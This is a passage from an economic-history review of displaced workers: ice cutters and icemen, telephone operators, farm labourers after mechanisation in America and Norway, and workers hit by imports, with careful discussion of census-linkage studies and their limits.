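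Pollution also hurt the natural ice trade. Sparling's *The Glory Days of Hudson Valley Ice Harvesting* cites a 1909 newspaper report that New York's health department had condemned 41 ice houses around Albany, Troy and Rensselaer. Meanwhile, large companies bought up the local ice firms and invested in refrigeration equipment closer to New York City. Any jobs in the new plants were therefore far from the villages that were losing the old jobs.

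Factory ice replaced ice cut from the river, but it still had to be delivered by wagon. Chicago used between 575,000 and 900,000 tons of ice a year in the 1880s and 2.5 million tons in 1922, so there was much more ice to deliver. Haustein's census counts also suggest that the delivery trade grew. Among working men aged 18 to 60 with at least one son, the number in ice retailing rose from 7,500 in 1920 to 14,572 in 1930, an increase of 94 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the rest of wholesale and retail trade. Census-takers may have recorded the trade more clearly in 1930, which would exaggerate the growth, but a decline is unlikely.

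The first household refrigerators were loud and expensive, and some leaked poisonous gas. In 1927 General Electric introduced the Monitor Top, which a household could simply plug in. The average price of a refrigerator, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half between 1925 and 1935. As a share of a typical family's yearly income, it fell from about 30 per cent to 14 per cent. By 1940, 62 per cent of Chicago households had mechanical refrigeration, while 27 per cent still used ice. Manufacturers stopped making refrigerators during the Second World War, which gave the remaining icemen a few more years of work. By 1950 only about 5 per cent of Chicago households used ice.

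### The cutters' other jobs

Harris and Pickman repeat an 1884 estimate that the Hudson ice trade employed up to 20,000 seasonal workers. Their figures for the winter of 1900–01 suggest a smaller workforce. At least 6,000 men worked between Catskill and Troy, a stretch that produced two-thirds of the river's ice. If the rest of the river needed as many men per ton, the total would have been about 9,000.

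To find out who these people were, Harris and Pickman took the 66 names on the 1889 payroll of an ice house near the village of New Baltimore and looked for them in the census and directories of 1892. They traced 20. Six were farmers, five were labourers and three were river pilots or boatmen. The rest were two carpenters, a painter, a stonemason, a butcher and an engineer who apparently ran the ice house's steam engine. One of the farmers owned 139 acres and one of the carpenters owned 92.

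The 46 untraced people may have been poorer. A farmer with 139 acres is easier to find in a village directory than a labourer who spent the season in a boarding house, so land or a craft was probably less common among all the cutters than among the 20 who were traced. The records also date from about 30 years before the trade collapsed, so they are evidence of what cutters did for the rest of the year, but not of what they did after the ice work had gone.

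Losing a winter's wage is usually less serious than losing a trade. *Kennebec Ice* (Fishermen's Voice, 2000) reports that most men on the ice in Maine earned $1.50 to $2 a day and worked six days a week. Suppose a farmhand earned $300 during the rest of the year and $54 from six weeks on the ice at $1.50 a day. Without the ice he would lose 15 per cent of his income but keep his main job and its skills. A handloom weaver had no other main job to return to when the price of his cloth collapsed.

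Losing ice work could still cause hardship, because farming, brickmaking and river transport all stopped in winter and the cutters had few other ways to earn. A labourer with no savings might struggle without the income, though a carpenter with 92 acres could manage. Cutters had already lost this income temporarily in warm winters. When the ice harvest failed in 1880, the *Catskill Examiner* reported that the labouring class felt the loss of ice work "very severely" and that local businesses suffered too. Hand spinning had also filled the winter months for many British families, and some of them needed poor relief after it disappeared.

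### Maine and Norway

The Hudson's bad winter in 1880 probably contributed to a rush for ice in Maine. According to a census report reprinted in Farm Collector, 4,000 men and 350 horses worked day and night on the Kennebec River in the winter of 1879–80. Dealers hired "every idle workman" along the river, and Maine's harvest reached about 1.3 million tons. Cutters also came from nearby towns, and from logging camps after the season's felling had finished. From 1886 the Kennebec alone produced more than a million tons a year for about a decade. The last load left the Chelsea ice house in 1919.

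In Norway, too, ice cutting was a sideline. *Melting Markets* (Blain, 2006) describes it as suitable part-time work for farmers and ships' crews, who were normally idle in winter. Around 1900 Norway exported more than a million tons of ice a year, over half of it to Britain. By 1920 exports had fallen to 5 per cent of their 1910 level.

The Norwegian trade ended abruptly because of war as well as machinery. British fishing ports began to make their own ice after a shortage in 1898, and Grimsby's imports from Norway fell by two-thirds between 1901 and 1902. Yet in 1911 British ice-makers could produce only 500 of the 2,000 tons that customers used each day. Then the German blockade of the North Sea cut British ice imports from 107,136 tons in the first half of 1914 to 21,182 tons in the first half of 1915. Blain concludes that the war sped up a change already under way. She does not trace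 what the farmers and sailors did next.

Popular accounts give much larger employment totals than the local evidence supports. According to the Antique Ice Tool Museum's *1880*, an estimated 90,000 people and 25,000 horses worked in New York City's natural ice trade at its peak. Hiles's 1893 trade manual, *The Ice Crop*, gives about the same numbers for the whole United States, and includes both "constant and temporary" employment. Hiles named no source, and his total covers deliverymen and others as well as cutters, so it does not show how many cutters lost their work.

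### How Haustein followed the icemen

To measure how refrigerators affected icemen, Haustein compared 3,890 fathers who worked in ice retailing in 1930 with about 305,000 fathers in other wholesale and retail trades. He used linked censuses to find each man again in 1940, and did the same for men in the three earlier censuses. In the 1940 census, the share of households with an electric refrigerator ranged from zero to 92 per cent across counties.

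Counties with many refrigerators tended to be more urban and better educated, so icemen there might have changed jobs more often anyway. Haustein therefore used triple differences, as Cockriel had for shoemakers. He compared icemen with other traders, the 1930s with earlier decades, and counties where many households bought refrigerators with counties where few did.

Suppose that in the 1920s, in each of two counties, 70 of every 100 icemen and 60 of every 100 other traders left their industry. In the 1930s the figures rise to 84 and 63 in the county with many refrigerators, and to 73 and 62 in the county with few:

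many refrigerators: (84 − 70) − (63 − 60) = 11

few refrigerators: (73 − 70) − (62 − 60) = 1

estimated effect: 11 − 1 = 10 more icemen leaving out of every 100

Subtracting the other traders removes the effect of anything that hit all of a county's traders alike, such as a local slump, and subtracting the second county removes the effect of anything that hit icemen everywhere. The result would still be wrong if something other than refrigerators had pushed icemen, but not other traders, out of their industry only in the counties that were buying refrigerators. Haustein found no clear sign of such a pattern before 1930.

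### What happened to them by 1940

Each extra percentage point of refrigerator ownership made icemen 0.29 points more likely to have left their industry ten years later. It also lowered their occupational income score by 0.33 per cent. Nationally, ownership rose from 8.8 to 45.8 per cent of households between 1930 and 1940, or by 37 points:

leaving the industry: 0.29 × 37 = 10.7, or about 11 percentage points

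occupational income: 0.33 × 37 = 12.2, or about 12 per cent lower

Elsewhere in the paper Haustein puts ownership in 1940 at 56 per cent. That would make the rise 47 points and the two effects about 14 points and 16 per cent.

Icemen changed jobs often even before refrigerators spread. About 70 per cent of those in the trade in 1920 had left it by 1930, although wrongly matched census records probably inflate that figure. If 70 of every 100 would have left anyway, the refrigerator pushed out about 11 of the other 30. The true number may be higher, because Haustein could not separate ice dealers from fuel dealers in the 1940 census, so an iceman who had switched entirely to coal counts as having stayed.

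The icemen were also about 8 percentage points more likely to change occupation. For a typical difference in exposure between counties (one standard deviation), the effect is about 3 points, less than half the effect Cockriel found for shoemakers.

Haustein found no average effect on whether icemen had jobs or moved to another county, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. Allowing for the usual margin of error, a 37-percentage-point rise in refrigerator ownership could have lowered icemen's employment rate by as much as 7 points or raised it by as much as 3. It could also have made them anywhere from about 10 points less likely to 8 points more likely to move to another county. These estimates suggest that refrigerators did not cause mass unemployment among icemen, though a smaller rise in unemployment could easily have gone undetected.

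Fathers aged 40 or under became 16 percentage points more likely to leave the industry, and their occupational income fell by about 14 per cent. Older fathers were no more likely to change industry, but they became 5 percentage points more likely to leave the labour force. Haustein concludes that younger men bore most of the burden. The income evidence for this is weaker, because the estimated loss for older men is slightly larger, though less certain.

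Employees became about 14 percentage points more likely to leave the industry, while owners were no more likely to leave but became about 28 points less likely to work for themselves. Among icemen who were self-employed in 1930, the share reporting a managerial occupation fell from 74 per cent that year to 34 per cent in 1940. Haustein suggests that owners knew the suppliers and the business well enough to find jobs within the industry. Some may have ended up delivering coal or oil for someone else.

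### How much income they lost

The estimated loss of 12 per cent is less certain than the estimate of how many men left. Haustein based it on each occupation's typical income in 1950, not on what the icemen themselves earned. When he used a measure that also accounts for a worker's industry, age and race, the loss was about 6 per cent.

His main calculation is also very sensitive to men with no recorded occupation, who have a score of zero. To express losses as percentages, he converted the scores to a scale that works like a logarithm but allows zeros. On that scale a typical iceman's score is about 4.1 and a zero stays at zero. If three more icemen in every 100 had ended up without a recorded occupation, the average would have fallen by 0.03 × 4.1 = 0.12, which is the entire estimated loss. Part of the 12 per cent could therefore come from a few men who stopped working, rather than from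 lower pay among the rest.

Haustein's results support this. Among men still in the labour force ten years later, the estimated loss was about 6 per cent for former employees and 5 per cent for former owners, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. For icemen who kept working, 5 or 6 per cent is a better guess than 12. But the score would not reflect the loss of an iceman who kept his route and lost half his customers.

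### The icemen's sons

Refrigerators appear to have cut short the schooling of some icemen's sons. Haustein followed boys aged six to nine to see whether they were still at school ten years later, when they were 16 to 19. Before refrigerators spread, 36 per cent of icemen's sons were still at school at that age. The 37-point rise in refrigerator ownership lowered their chance of still being at school by almost 20 percentage points. They also became about 12 points more likely to be working or looking for work, although that result is weaker.

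The effect was clearest among the sons of self-employed icemen and came from families in which the father had given up his business. This suggests that the boys left school because their families needed money, not to help in the family firm.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. The margin of error runs from about 5 points to more than 30, and the estimate falls to 14 points when Haustein adjusts for the kinds of people who are hard to link between censuses. The estimate also compares icemen's sons only with other traders' sons, so icemen's sons may have stayed at school as long as earlier boys had while other traders' sons stayed longer. Haustein also cites a study of men who lost their jobs to Prohibition, which found that their sons got slightly more schooling.

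Sons who were already between about 10 and 17 when refrigerators spread did not fare measurably worse than comparable sons of other traders. Ten years later they were as likely to have jobs, and their occupations paid about as well. Most had probably finished school before their fathers' business declined. The oldest were only 27 when these outcomes were measured, which is too young to judge a career.

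### The Depression and the men left out

The 1930s were a bad time to lose any job. Retail sales fell by an average of 45 per cent across American counties between 1929 and 1933. Haustein's estimate of the refrigerator's effect did not change when he allowed for the ice trade shrinking more where the slump was deeper. But he ran that check on the size of the combined ice and fuel trade in each county, not on the fathers' jobs and incomes. For the fathers, he relied on comparing them with other traders, who lived through the same local slump.

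That comparison cannot show whether icemen would have done better in good times. Morin found in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption* that cheaper electricity reduced demand for labour in the concrete industry, and reduced it more in counties where the Depression was worse. The slump might similarly have made refrigerators more harmful to icemen, by leaving them fewer jobs to move to. Haustein's estimates are therefore a better guide to the effects of losing a trade in a depression than in a boom.

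His sample also omits many icemen. It includes only men with at least one son. Nearly all of these men were married, and single men may have found it easier to move away. It also leaves out dealers who sold both ice and coal, who probably lost less because they had another business. Only about a third of the fathers could be found in the next census, and immigrants, who made up more than a quarter of the icemen in the sample, are especially hard to link between censuses.

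### Ice as a story of painless progress

Writers often use the ice trade as a cheerful example of technological change. Human Progress' *This summer remember that ice was once a luxury* attributes the end of the trade to innovation and describes how technology solved ice shortages. Technologist's *The turbulent world of technological unemployment* mentions that thousands of jobs disappeared but not what the workers did afterwards. Andrew Robichaud, a historian at Boston University, says earlier historians liked to tell "triumphalist stories" of American capitalism and made Tudor one of their heroes.

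The claim that ice workers suffered little is most convincing for the 1920s. Factory ice gave customers a supply that didn't depend on the weather, delivery work grew, and many of the cutters probably had other jobs. But the evidence on cutters comes from what 20 people did long before the trade collapsed. Nobody has looked systematically for distress among them, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that there was none. Historians made the same mistake about hand spinners when they took a lack of reported distress as a sign that few had suffered.

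It is much less convincing for the icemen. Whatever households gained from refrigerators, many owners lost their businesses, some older men stopped working, and some boys probably left school early. These losses would hardly appear in unemployment figures. The trade was also still shrinking in 1940, when Haustein's evidence ends. Some icemen may have found better work in the wartime boom, and others may have lost their routes only when refrigerator production resumed. The 1950 census could help settle this, but Haustein judged that the links available so far might bias the results.

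## Telephone operators and farm workers in the twentieth century

The linked-census studies of shoemakers, ironworkers and icemen follow men, but two economists used family trees to trace American telephone operators, nearly all of whom were women. At the first census after dial telephones replaced most of their work, many of these operators had moved to lower-paid occupations or stopped working. Younger women who might otherwise have become operators mostly found other jobs. Two studies of farm machinery, one American and one Norwegian, seem to contradict each other about whether displaced workers did badly.

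### From switchboard to dial

In a manual telephone exchange, every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard, where an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a socket. This worked well in small towns, but it became costly as more people bought telephones, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of subscribers (N):

possible connections = N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

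A telephone exchange with 100 subscribers had 4,950 possible connections, while one with 10,000, about the most that a single exchange served, had nearly 50 million. In large cities, a call also had to pass through more operators.

In a mechanical exchange, callers made the connection themselves. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of switches at the exchange until the circuit was complete. Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, but this work required more experience, and the women who did it tended to be older.

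Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that telephone operators made up about 2 per cent of working women in the United States in 1920, and 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. Their main employer, the telephone company AT&T, was by then the largest employer in the country. It hired no Black operators until after 1940.

Operators left so often that far more women did the job over the years than held it at any one time. Turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, according to internal AT&T memos. At that rate, a company would have to hire 400 women in a decade to keep 100 operators. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that almost 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

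AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. They made up 32 per cent of the telephones in its system by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the changeover took only minutes. In cities of up to 100,000 people, it usually covered the whole city at once. Similar places changed over at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, another manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939.

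These differences in timing make the conversion a good test of the effects of automation. The machine replaced one well-defined task on a known date, so researchers can compare cities before and after they converted with cities that kept their switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample has 2,845 cities, of which 261 had converted by 1940.

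The comparison would understate the harm from automation if AT&T had chosen cities where young women already had many other jobs available. City size was by far the best predictor of conversion, so Feigenbaum and Gross allow for different trends in larger and smaller cities. Young women's employment had been changing at similar rates in both groups before the conversions, and adjusting for expected job growth did not change the results.

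### Young women who started work later

After a city converted to dial service, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry fell by only 16 per cent between 1930 and 1940, from 182,000 to 153,000, but the number who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell by about 60 per cent, from 108,000 to 42,000. As in English bootmaking, the decline came mainly from fewer young people entering the trade.

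They found work elsewhere. This table shows how conversion changed the percentage of young working women in each occupation, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Sales clerk | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |
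| Office machine operator | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Other office clerk | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Women in their early twenties often took secretarial jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work, and their average occupational income score hardly changed. Teenagers more often worked in restaurants, which paid less, and their average score fell by about 2 per cent.

The share of all young women who were working rose by 0.03 percentage points, which is effectively zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. Conversion had removed operator jobs equal in number to 0.66 per cent of these women, so the data cannot firmly rule out an equal fall in employment. Feigenbaum and Gross also count women as working if they were in the labour force and reported an occupation, which may include some who were looking for a job.

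Cheaper or better telephone service does not explain why employment held up. AT&T typically raised its charges after converting to dialling, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, this means the productivity effect was small, so the replacement jobs had to come from elsewhere.

Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. In an earlier version of *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), they also found more job advertisements for secretarial and restaurant work after conversions.

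This is good evidence of a reinstatement effect in office work. The evidence is weaker for restaurants, where the new jobs did not spread to new industries in the same way. Restaurants may have hired more women because the women would accept lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in wages, but their wage data are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

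Replacement work also depended on local conditions. Young women's employment did fall after conversion in cities where the early Depression was most severe. Young women also fared worse in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, where most jobs went to men.

### What happened to existing operators

To follow individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to find them under their married names. They illustrate the difficulty with Daisy Fay, a character in *The Great Gatsby* who becomes Daisy Buchanan when she marries. A computer searching the next census for Daisy Fay would find nobody, or the wrong woman. But a descendant might know both names and have attached both census records to Daisy's page on FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees.

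Feigenbaum and Gross began with 96,183 operators in the 1920 census and 61,110 in the 1930 census. They found just over a third of them on FamilySearch, and about half of those had a link to the next census. This left 27,473 women, or about 17 per cent of the original group. They compared the operators with working women from the same neighbourhoods who were similar in age, race, birthplace and family circumstances.

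The sample probably includes too few women who never had children, because people usually make FamilySearch pages for their own ancestors. Such women were also more likely to stay in work. Feigenbaum and Gross give more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to link, but they can base these weights only on the first census, where a single woman of 20 who later had children looks the same as one who did not. Reassuringly, the results were similar for women who stayed single or were already married.

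By the next census, operators whose cities had converted in the meantime were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than they would otherwise have been, and about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Many would have left the job anyway, and conversion reduced the number who stayed by about a third.

Women over 25 lost the most. They were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely to be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working, so roughly half of those who lost these jobs appear to have left paid work. Older icemen had also become more likely to leave the labour force. The effect on whether younger operators worked at all was smaller and less certain.

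Operators who were still working were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. On average, their occupations paid 5 to 6 per cent less than they would have without the conversion. The article's text suggests a wider gap, with occupational pay falling 5 per cent for these women and rising 8 per cent for other operators, but its regression results do not support this.

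Few found similar work. Conversion made operators only 1 percentage point more likely to have a different job in the telephone industry, and it had no clear effect on their chance of running a switchboard for a hotel, hospital or other business. Some older operators moved away. Unmarried women over 25 may also have become more likely to marry, but the evidence is weak.

For a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, Ethel Best surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after they were displaced, the telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities. Another 33 had found work in other industries, including ten in shops, eight in offices and seven at private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

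Displaced telephone operators received little organised help. Telephone companies transferred some of them and asked local businesses to look for openings for others. The United States had no national unemployment insurance until 1935. The loss may have been modest for women who had planned to leave work soon. Women who had built a career as operators had the most to lose, because few other jobs offered women a career.

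### Why the conversion took until 1978

Inventors had developed mechanical switching by 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones for another 30 years. It replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine why automation took so long at a rich company that made its own equipment.

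AT&T was slow to automate at first, partly because the operators' work affected almost everything else the company did, including its equipment, prices, billing and dealings with customers. An automatic exchange was of limited use until AT&T had adapted these other activities. The company also had to improve the technology, because early automatic equipment compared poorly with manual operation on cost and performance.

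Even after these problems were solved, small exchanges had little reason to convert. The main benefit of mechanical switching was that costs rose more slowly as a network became more complicated, and a rural exchange had few possible connections. Dial service spread as the machinery improved and local networks grew. The Depression and the Second World War slowed its spread further, but neither lasted long enough to explain the delay.

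At a hearing in 1940, Congress was warned that telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years. It took 38 years. The slow national change gave later generations time to adjust, but it was less help to operators whose own exchanges converted overnight.

### Farm machinery in the United States

More than 30 per cent of working-age American men worked in agriculture in 1910, when practical tractors were just coming onto the market. Over the next ten years, farmers bought tractors, along with larger ploughs and other implements to use with them. On farms that government researchers later surveyed, the labour needed for a set of basic crop tasks fell from 8.7 hours in 1909 to 7.5 hours in 1919.

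In *Essays in Labor Economics*, French (2022) used linked censuses to follow male farm workers from 1910 to 1920, and some of them to 1940. He measured mechanisation by the growth in the value of farm equipment per acre in each county. A simple comparison between counties could mislead, because farmers may have bought machines to replace men who had already left for better jobs.

To get round this, French used the ruggedness of the land as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how much machinery farmers buy but should not affect workers in any other way. Tractors and wide implements worked badly on uneven ground. He measured how much the height of a county's most fertile land varied over distances of about ten metres, then compared men in smoother counties with men in more rugged counties in the same state.

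Two checks support the method. After adjusting for soil and other conditions, rugged counties had about the same farm output per worker as smoother ones in 1900, but clearly less in 1920, when tractors had begun to spread. Men outside agriculture were no more likely to change occupation in counties where smoother land had encouraged mechanisation than in other counties.

French finds that farm workers were 3.7 percentage points more likely to leave agriculture by 1920 in counties where mechanisation was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between counties. On average, 31.7 per cent left. Hired labourers became about 10 points more likely to leave. The effect on farmers and their relatives was only a quarter as large and not clearly different from zero. Farmers who stayed benefited from higher output per worker, even after French subtracted the cost of their land and equipment.

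By French's estimate, machinery accounted for at most 9 per cent of departures from farming between 1910 and 1920. Hired labourers who left usually moved into better-paid work. Their new occupations paid an average of $1,045 a year at 1940 wages, compared with $776 for all the men who had been hired labourers in 1910.

The men pushed out by machines seem to have gained less than others who left, or to have lost. Former labourers from highly mechanised counties entered lower-paid occupations than those from other counties. Among the few whom French could find still employed in 1940, one standard deviation more mechanisation was associated with wages about a third lower. This estimate is too large to take at face value, because his other estimates imply that machines had pushed out only about one in six of these men, and so few could hardly have lowered the average that much. The estimate is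 also imprecise, and the men who left mechanised counties may have differed from the others in ways the census did not record, although they were equally likely to be able to read and write.

Hired labourers as a whole, including those who stayed in farming, were not clearly worse off in the more mechanised counties. They were also no more likely to be out of work or to have moved to another county. French's evidence therefore suggests that a minority of labourers lost out, and that they mostly took poorer jobs close to home.

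Their sons' earnings were similarly divided. Farmers' sons from highly mechanised counties earned more in 1940 than farmers' sons from elsewhere, while the sons of labourers who had left farming in those counties earned less than the sons of similar labourers who had left it elsewhere. Schooling may be part of the reason, but French's estimates of its effect are imprecise.

French also built a model of the whole economy to compare gains with losses. In it, mechanisation made 84 per cent of people better off over their lifetimes and 16 per cent worse off. The losses came to 11 per cent of the gains, and about a fifth of the losses fell on children. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how easily people can change occupation.

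### Milking machines in Norway

Unmarried women, usually aged 16 to 25, did most of the hand milking on Norwegian dairy farms, while men generally worked outdoors. In 1951 the government lifted restrictions on importing farm equipment, and milking machines spread quickly. *技術革新は女性の労働をどう変えたか* (孔, 2026), a Japanese review of research on the change, reports that women's farm employment fell by about 80 per cent over the same period.

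*Gender-Biased Technological Change* (Ager, Goñi and Salvanes, 2023) combined the national population register with farm censuses to compare women from municipalities where many farms had adopted the machines with women from municipalities where fewer had. The American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026) summarises the published study, which covers about 725,000 Norwegians. One part of the study follows people who turned 16 in 1970 for the next 25 years.

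During the first five years, women from places with more machines ranked lower in the income distribution, by 4 to 13 percentiles for each additional machine per farm. One machine per farm is a large difference, roughly that between a place where every farm had a machine and a place where none did. The gap began to reverse after about 15 years. After 20 to 25 years, these women ranked higher than women from places with fewer machines and had gained about 5 percentiles relative to men.

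Young women left for the cities at higher rates than men. There they were more likely to earn a degree and take skilled work, especially in Norway's growing services and public sector. Some of the early fall in income may reflect the years they spent studying.

City work paid much better, yet many women had stayed on the farms. One explanation is that moving was socially difficult for them, which kept many in low-paid work even though they were well suited to professional and office jobs. The machines removed a reason to stay. Men had less reason to leave because they could find forestry or construction work nearby, and the eldest son usually inherited the farm. The women's higher incomes do not measure what they lost by leaving their families and communities.

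### Why the farm results differ

Most of the Norwegian women in these income results were new entrants to the workforce. They turned 16 almost two decades after the import restrictions ended, so many had probably never milked cows for a living. They were more like the American teenagers who never became telephone operators than like the operators over 25. Even the earlier milkmaids usually did the job for only a few years before marriage. French, by contrast, followed men who were already between 22 and 55 in 1910 and often had families to support.

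The Norwegians also moved to places with better jobs and studied for them, at a time when the public sector was hiring. American labourers displaced by machines generally stayed in the same county. Those still working in 1940 had also lived through the Depression, which left them fewer chances to recover.

The findings conflict partly because the studies compare different groups. Ager and colleagues compare women from more and less mechanised places, whether or not they ever worked on a farm. French finds losses when he compares labourers who left farming in more mechanised counties with those who left it elsewhere, but no clear loss when he compares all hired labourers. The Norwegian averages could likewise hide some women who lost their work and never found anything better.

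## Workers exposed to foreign competition

Imports can eliminate jobs just as machines can, but the work goes to people in another country. Two waves of imports are unusually well documented. When New World grain reached Britain in the later nineteenth century, many people left the wheat-growing districts for the towns. When Chinese manufactured goods reached the United States in large quantities after 2000, most of the factory workers who competed with them stayed where they were. Their home areas eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, but most of the new jobs went to other people.

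### Cheap grain in Victorian Britain

Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, but grain imports hurt its farmers most from about 1870, once railways had reached the American Midwest and steamships had made the Atlantic crossing cheaper. New World countries such as the United States, Canada and Argentina supplied 43 per cent of Britain's wheat imports in 1871 and 95 per cent in 1901. Between those years the price of wheat fell by 26 per cent relative to meat, milk, wool and other livestock products.

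*The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) measured the effect on more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales. The east is drier and flatter than the west and grows better wheat, while the west is better for grazing. The paper compared parishes whose soil and climate suited wheat with parishes where wheat grew less well. Population had followed similar trends in both groups before 1846. By 1901 it was about 18 per cent lower in the wheat parishes than if they had kept pace with the others, and property values were about 24 per cent lower. Some people who left probably settled in the comparison parishes, so the 18 per cent overstates how many people the wheat parishes lost.

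Farm machinery also displaced labourers in these years, but it does not explain the pattern well. Farmers cut the area under cereals by 29 per cent between 1871 and 1901 and increased permanent pasture by 35 per cent, whereas better machines for growing grain should have encouraged them to grow more of it. Keeping sheep and cattle takes much less hired labour than ploughing, weeding and harvesting, so labourers lost more work than farmers did. Poor relief rose in the wheat districts compared with elsewhere, but the gap narrowed towards the end of the century, probably because so many people had left.

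Heblich and colleagues also used linked censuses to follow individual men. On average, about 30 per cent of men moved to a different registration district, an area of some 26,000 people, between one census and the next. From the 1850s to the 1890s, this share rose by 5.3 percentage points more in wheat parishes than in others, mainly because more men moved from the country to towns. Men in wheat parishes also became more likely to change both occupation and district, but no more likely to change occupation without moving. The data do not include the men's pay, so they cannot show whether work in towns made up for what the men had lost.

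### How economists measure exposure to Chinese imports

China's exports grew quickly from the early 1990s, after the government's economic reforms, and faster still after the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists use the term "China shock" for this growth, which lasted until about 2010, and for its effects on competing workers and places. The Chinese share of the manufactured goods that Americans bought rose from 0.7 per cent in 1991 to 2 per cent in 2000 and 7.9 per cent in 2007, then levelled off.

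Chinese firms competed far more with American furniture, clothing, toy and electronics factories than with most others. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the mix of industries in each commuting zone, a group of counties in which most residents also work, to calculate how exposed it was to Chinese competition.

exposure = sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in imports from China as a percentage of American purchases)

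The job shares are for 2000 and the import growth is for 2000 to 2007. The figure for American purchases is from 1991, before Chinese competition could have affected it much.

Suppose that two towns each have 20 per cent of their workers in factories. One town makes furniture and the other packs food. Imports of Chinese furniture grow by an amount equal to 30 per cent of the furniture Americans buy, and imports of Chinese food by 1 per cent:

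furniture town: 0.20 × 30 = 6

food town: 0.20 × 1 = 0.2

If the furniture town then loses five factory jobs for every 100 residents and the food town loses two, an economist would attribute the three extra losses to the furniture town's greater exposure. The towns began with equal shares of factory work, so a general decline in manufacturing should have affected them about equally. Autor and colleagues adjust for each area's manufacturing share for the same reason.

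Imports can also grow because of events in the United States. In a housing boom, Americans buy more Chinese furniture, but they buy more American furniture too. The furniture town would look highly exposed while its factories were busy, and the comparison would understate the damage from imports. If American furniture firms were failing because of bad management, shops would switch to Chinese suppliers and the comparison would overstate the damage.

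Autor and colleagues isolate the part of American import growth that came from changes in China by looking at how much more of each product China sold to eight other rich countries, including Denmark, Germany and Japan. A rise in American demand, such as from a housing boom in Florida, would not explain higher sales in those countries. If sales rise there as well as in the United States, the most likely reason is that Chinese factories have become cheaper or better. The researchers combine this measure with each area's mix of industries in 1990, before most of the shock. The method would still mislead if a change common to all rich countries, such as a new machine or a change of taste, had both increased imports from China and removed factory jobs.

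### What economists expected and first found

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that areas of the United States that competed heavily with China lost more manufacturing jobs than other areas, and that other local employers did not create enough work to replace them while imports were growing. This challenged the view of most economists in the 1990s, who expected trade with low-wage countries to do little harm to American workers because they assumed that people who lost factory jobs would move to other industries and regions, spreading the loss thinly across the country. Economists later found similar local losses in Germany, Norway, Spain, France, Britain, Italy and Australia.

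In 2014, Autor and co-authors studied individual workers. Those who had started in the most exposed industries changed employer and industry more often than similar workers in less exposed ones, but their earnings grew more slowly. Many had lost their jobs because their factory closed.

The data in most of this early research ended in about 2007, too soon to show whether anyone recovered. Much of it also used averages for each area rather than records that follow the same people for years.

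### How exposed places recovered

Autor and colleagues have such records for 2000 to 2019. They used payroll data covering nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states, linked to census and tax records. They compare areas one standard deviation apart in exposure, a large difference that is nearly three times the gap between the average manufacturing worker's area and the national average.

For every 1,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in 2000, the more exposed area had lost eight more manufacturing jobs than the less exposed one by 2010, and 14 more by 2019. Those 14 jobs were about 13 per cent of its manufacturing employment. Jobs outside manufacturing made up for only five of the eight lost by 2010. They then grew rapidly, and by 2019 the more exposed area had gained 35 more of them per 1,000 adults, so its total employment had risen by 21 more jobs per 1,000 adults.

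Yet the share of its adults who were working was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2010 and still about one point lower in 2019. The 2019 estimate is not statistically different from zero, so the share may have recovered more than this, but there is no sign that it rose along with the number of jobs.

Employment can grow while the ratio falls if the population grows faster. Imagine that a more exposed area starts with 1,000 adults, of whom 750 work. Measured against a less exposed area, it gains 21 jobs and 42 adults:

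at first: 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75.0%

later: 771 ÷ 1,042 = 74.0%

The figure of 42 is chosen to make the sum work, but it is realistic. Autor and colleagues estimate that the working-age population grew by 3 to 5 per cent more in the more exposed areas.

The table shows where the 21 extra jobs came from. Each figure is the difference from a less exposed area, in workers per 1,000 adults in 2000. The figure for people passing 64 is the total minus the other figures.

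| Change in who was working locally | Effect on employment by 2019 |
|---|---|
| More people who were under 18 in 2000 started work | +16.8 |
| More adults with no recorded job in 2000 started work | +10.4 |
| Fewer workers left for jobs in other areas | +2.9 |
| Fewer workers passed the age of 64 | +1.0 |
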